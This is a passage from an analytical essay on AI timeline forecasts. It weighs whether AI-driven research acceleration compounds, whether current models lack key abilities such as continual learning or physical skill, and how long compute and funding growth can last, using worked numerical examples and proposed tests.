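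A single speed-up in AI research doesn't show whether progress will keep accelerating. Suppose the next major improvement takes 12 months, and each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast but makes the following improvement 1.2 times as hard. The later improvements take 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1, and they all fit into five years, however many there are. If each improvement makes research only 1.1 times as fast, the later ones take 13.1 months, then 14.3, and progress slows down even though AI is speeding up research more than ever.

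METR's estimate for one company at one time fits either pattern. A second investigation in late 2027 could help tell them apart. If Anthropic were by then improving its models at four times the old pace, with people doing much less of the research, Erdil would have good reason to move his date earlier. If the pace were still about double after another year of better models, the loop would look weak, and forecasts that depend on it should move later.

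### Is something essential missing?

Marcus and LeCun expect present methods to fall short of human-level AI because those methods lack something people have, such as a proper understanding of the physical world. People who predict early dates expect companies to fix such gaps as they go along, without needing a discovery that takes decades.

ARC-AGI-3 bears on one supposed gap in AI's abilities, learning something new from little experience. Before releasing it, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and counted the actions they needed to finish each level. In the set-up that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more. The comparison included only people who had completed the level.

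Astra also invented a shorthand, a little like algebra, to keep track of objects and plans. When ARC Prize let it run code, it built its own tools. In one maze game, it wrote one program to find its way around, another for combat and a third to predict where the guards would go.

This is good evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat its training data. It is weaker evidence that AI learns as people do, because Astra had an enormous amount of training before it played the games. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which many jobs don't. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

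Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% without any retraining. Much of the problem was how the software handled its memory, but someone who saw only the first score could have concluded that Astra lacked some deep ability to plan. Other failures that look fundamental may have equally ordinary causes.

Learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, is much harder than remembering the rules until the end of a game. An employee who makes a mistake in January should handle the same problem better in June. The introduction to an interview in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* calls continual learning one of the big unsolved problems in AI, three years after ChatGPT. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories. Saved notes might be enough for a job such as handling insurance claims, where a person can write down most of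 what she learns, but they would help less with skills that nobody can put into words.

None of these tests includes physical work, which HLMI requires. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in fields beyond software, including self-driving and computer use, but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

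A field can be far behind without taking long to catch up. Suppose AI's horizon for some kind of physical work is only a thousandth of its horizon for software. It would take about ten doublings to reach the level that software has now:

| Time per doubling | Time to reach software's present level |
|---|---|
| 4 months | A little over 3 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |

So a clumsy robot doesn't prove that human-level AI is decades away. What matters is how fast robots are improving.

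Assembling flat-pack furniture, which Erdil and Barnett discussed, would be a good test of physical skill. If a robot could assemble a wardrobe it had never seen, in a stranger's bedroom and at about a person's speed, people who think physical skill will take decades should change their minds. To test continual learning, a company could give an AI system the same office job for a year. If the system were no better after that than a fresh copy, the result would support those who think something is missing.

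### Can computing power keep growing?

People who give early dates expect the computing power used for training to keep growing about threefold a year, at least until AI can do most AI research. Erdil expects fast growth until about 2030 and much slower growth after that. A thousandfold increase takes a little over six years if computing power grows threefold a year, and 17 years if it grows 1.5-fold.

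Progress could slow even before growth in total computing power does. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that AI's time horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

Invented figures show why that might happen. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1% of a company's training budget and grows tenfold a year, while the whole budget grows threefold:

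| Years from the start | Share of the budget used for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 123%, which is impossible |

Before the end of the fourth year, reinforcement learning can no longer grow faster than the whole budget. If it produced most of the recent gains, those gains should then slow. There was no clear slowdown by November 2026, when METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The post gives a median of about three years to AGI, so its author evidently doesn't expect the slowdown to last for decades.

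METR's finding that nothing was about to stop the acceleration at Anthropic also applies to computing power, but only for the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about the possible limits several times during the investigation. Its analysis of those limits is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

AI companies' own demand for chips is growing very fast. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers, up 62% from September. Another year of growth at that monthly rate would bring the figure to almost $800,000 a day, which is impossible. Chips that run agents for researchers can't serve paying customers at the same time. In ten of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers mentioned this conflict as a reason companies might keep their best models for themselves.

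Funding also limits growth. If the four largest spenders on data centres kept raising their spending by 84% a year, the latest rate, they would spend over $8 trillion in 2030 and about $15 trillion in 2031, or three-quarters of Erdil's $20 trillion for all remote work. Growth therefore has to slow by about then, unless AI revenue has already reached a large share of what workers earn now. That slowdown would come too late to affect a forecast of human-level AI in 2028, but people who expect it in the 2040s can't assume that today's growth will last until then.

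Better methods could make up for scarcer chips. Suppose chips and methods each triple what AI developers can do each year, for ninefold growth in total. If growth from chips fell to 1.5-fold but AI doubled the pace of research, methods would improve ninefold by tripling twice a year, and total growth would rise to 13.5-fold.

That works only if researchers can find better methods without many more chips for experiments, which Erdil doubts. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up without faster growth in computing power counts slightly against him, but an OpenAI staff survey supports him. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months, but only 30% of its computing power. This suggests that even with AI to help them, these researchers find chips harder to do without than colleagues.

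A shortage of chips would test both views. If computing power grew by only 50% in a year and AI kept improving at its old rate, that would undercut one of the main arguments for Erdil's forecast. If progress slowed as soon as the supply of chips did, people who expect AI research to accelerate by itself would have to explain why better methods hadn't made up for the shortage.
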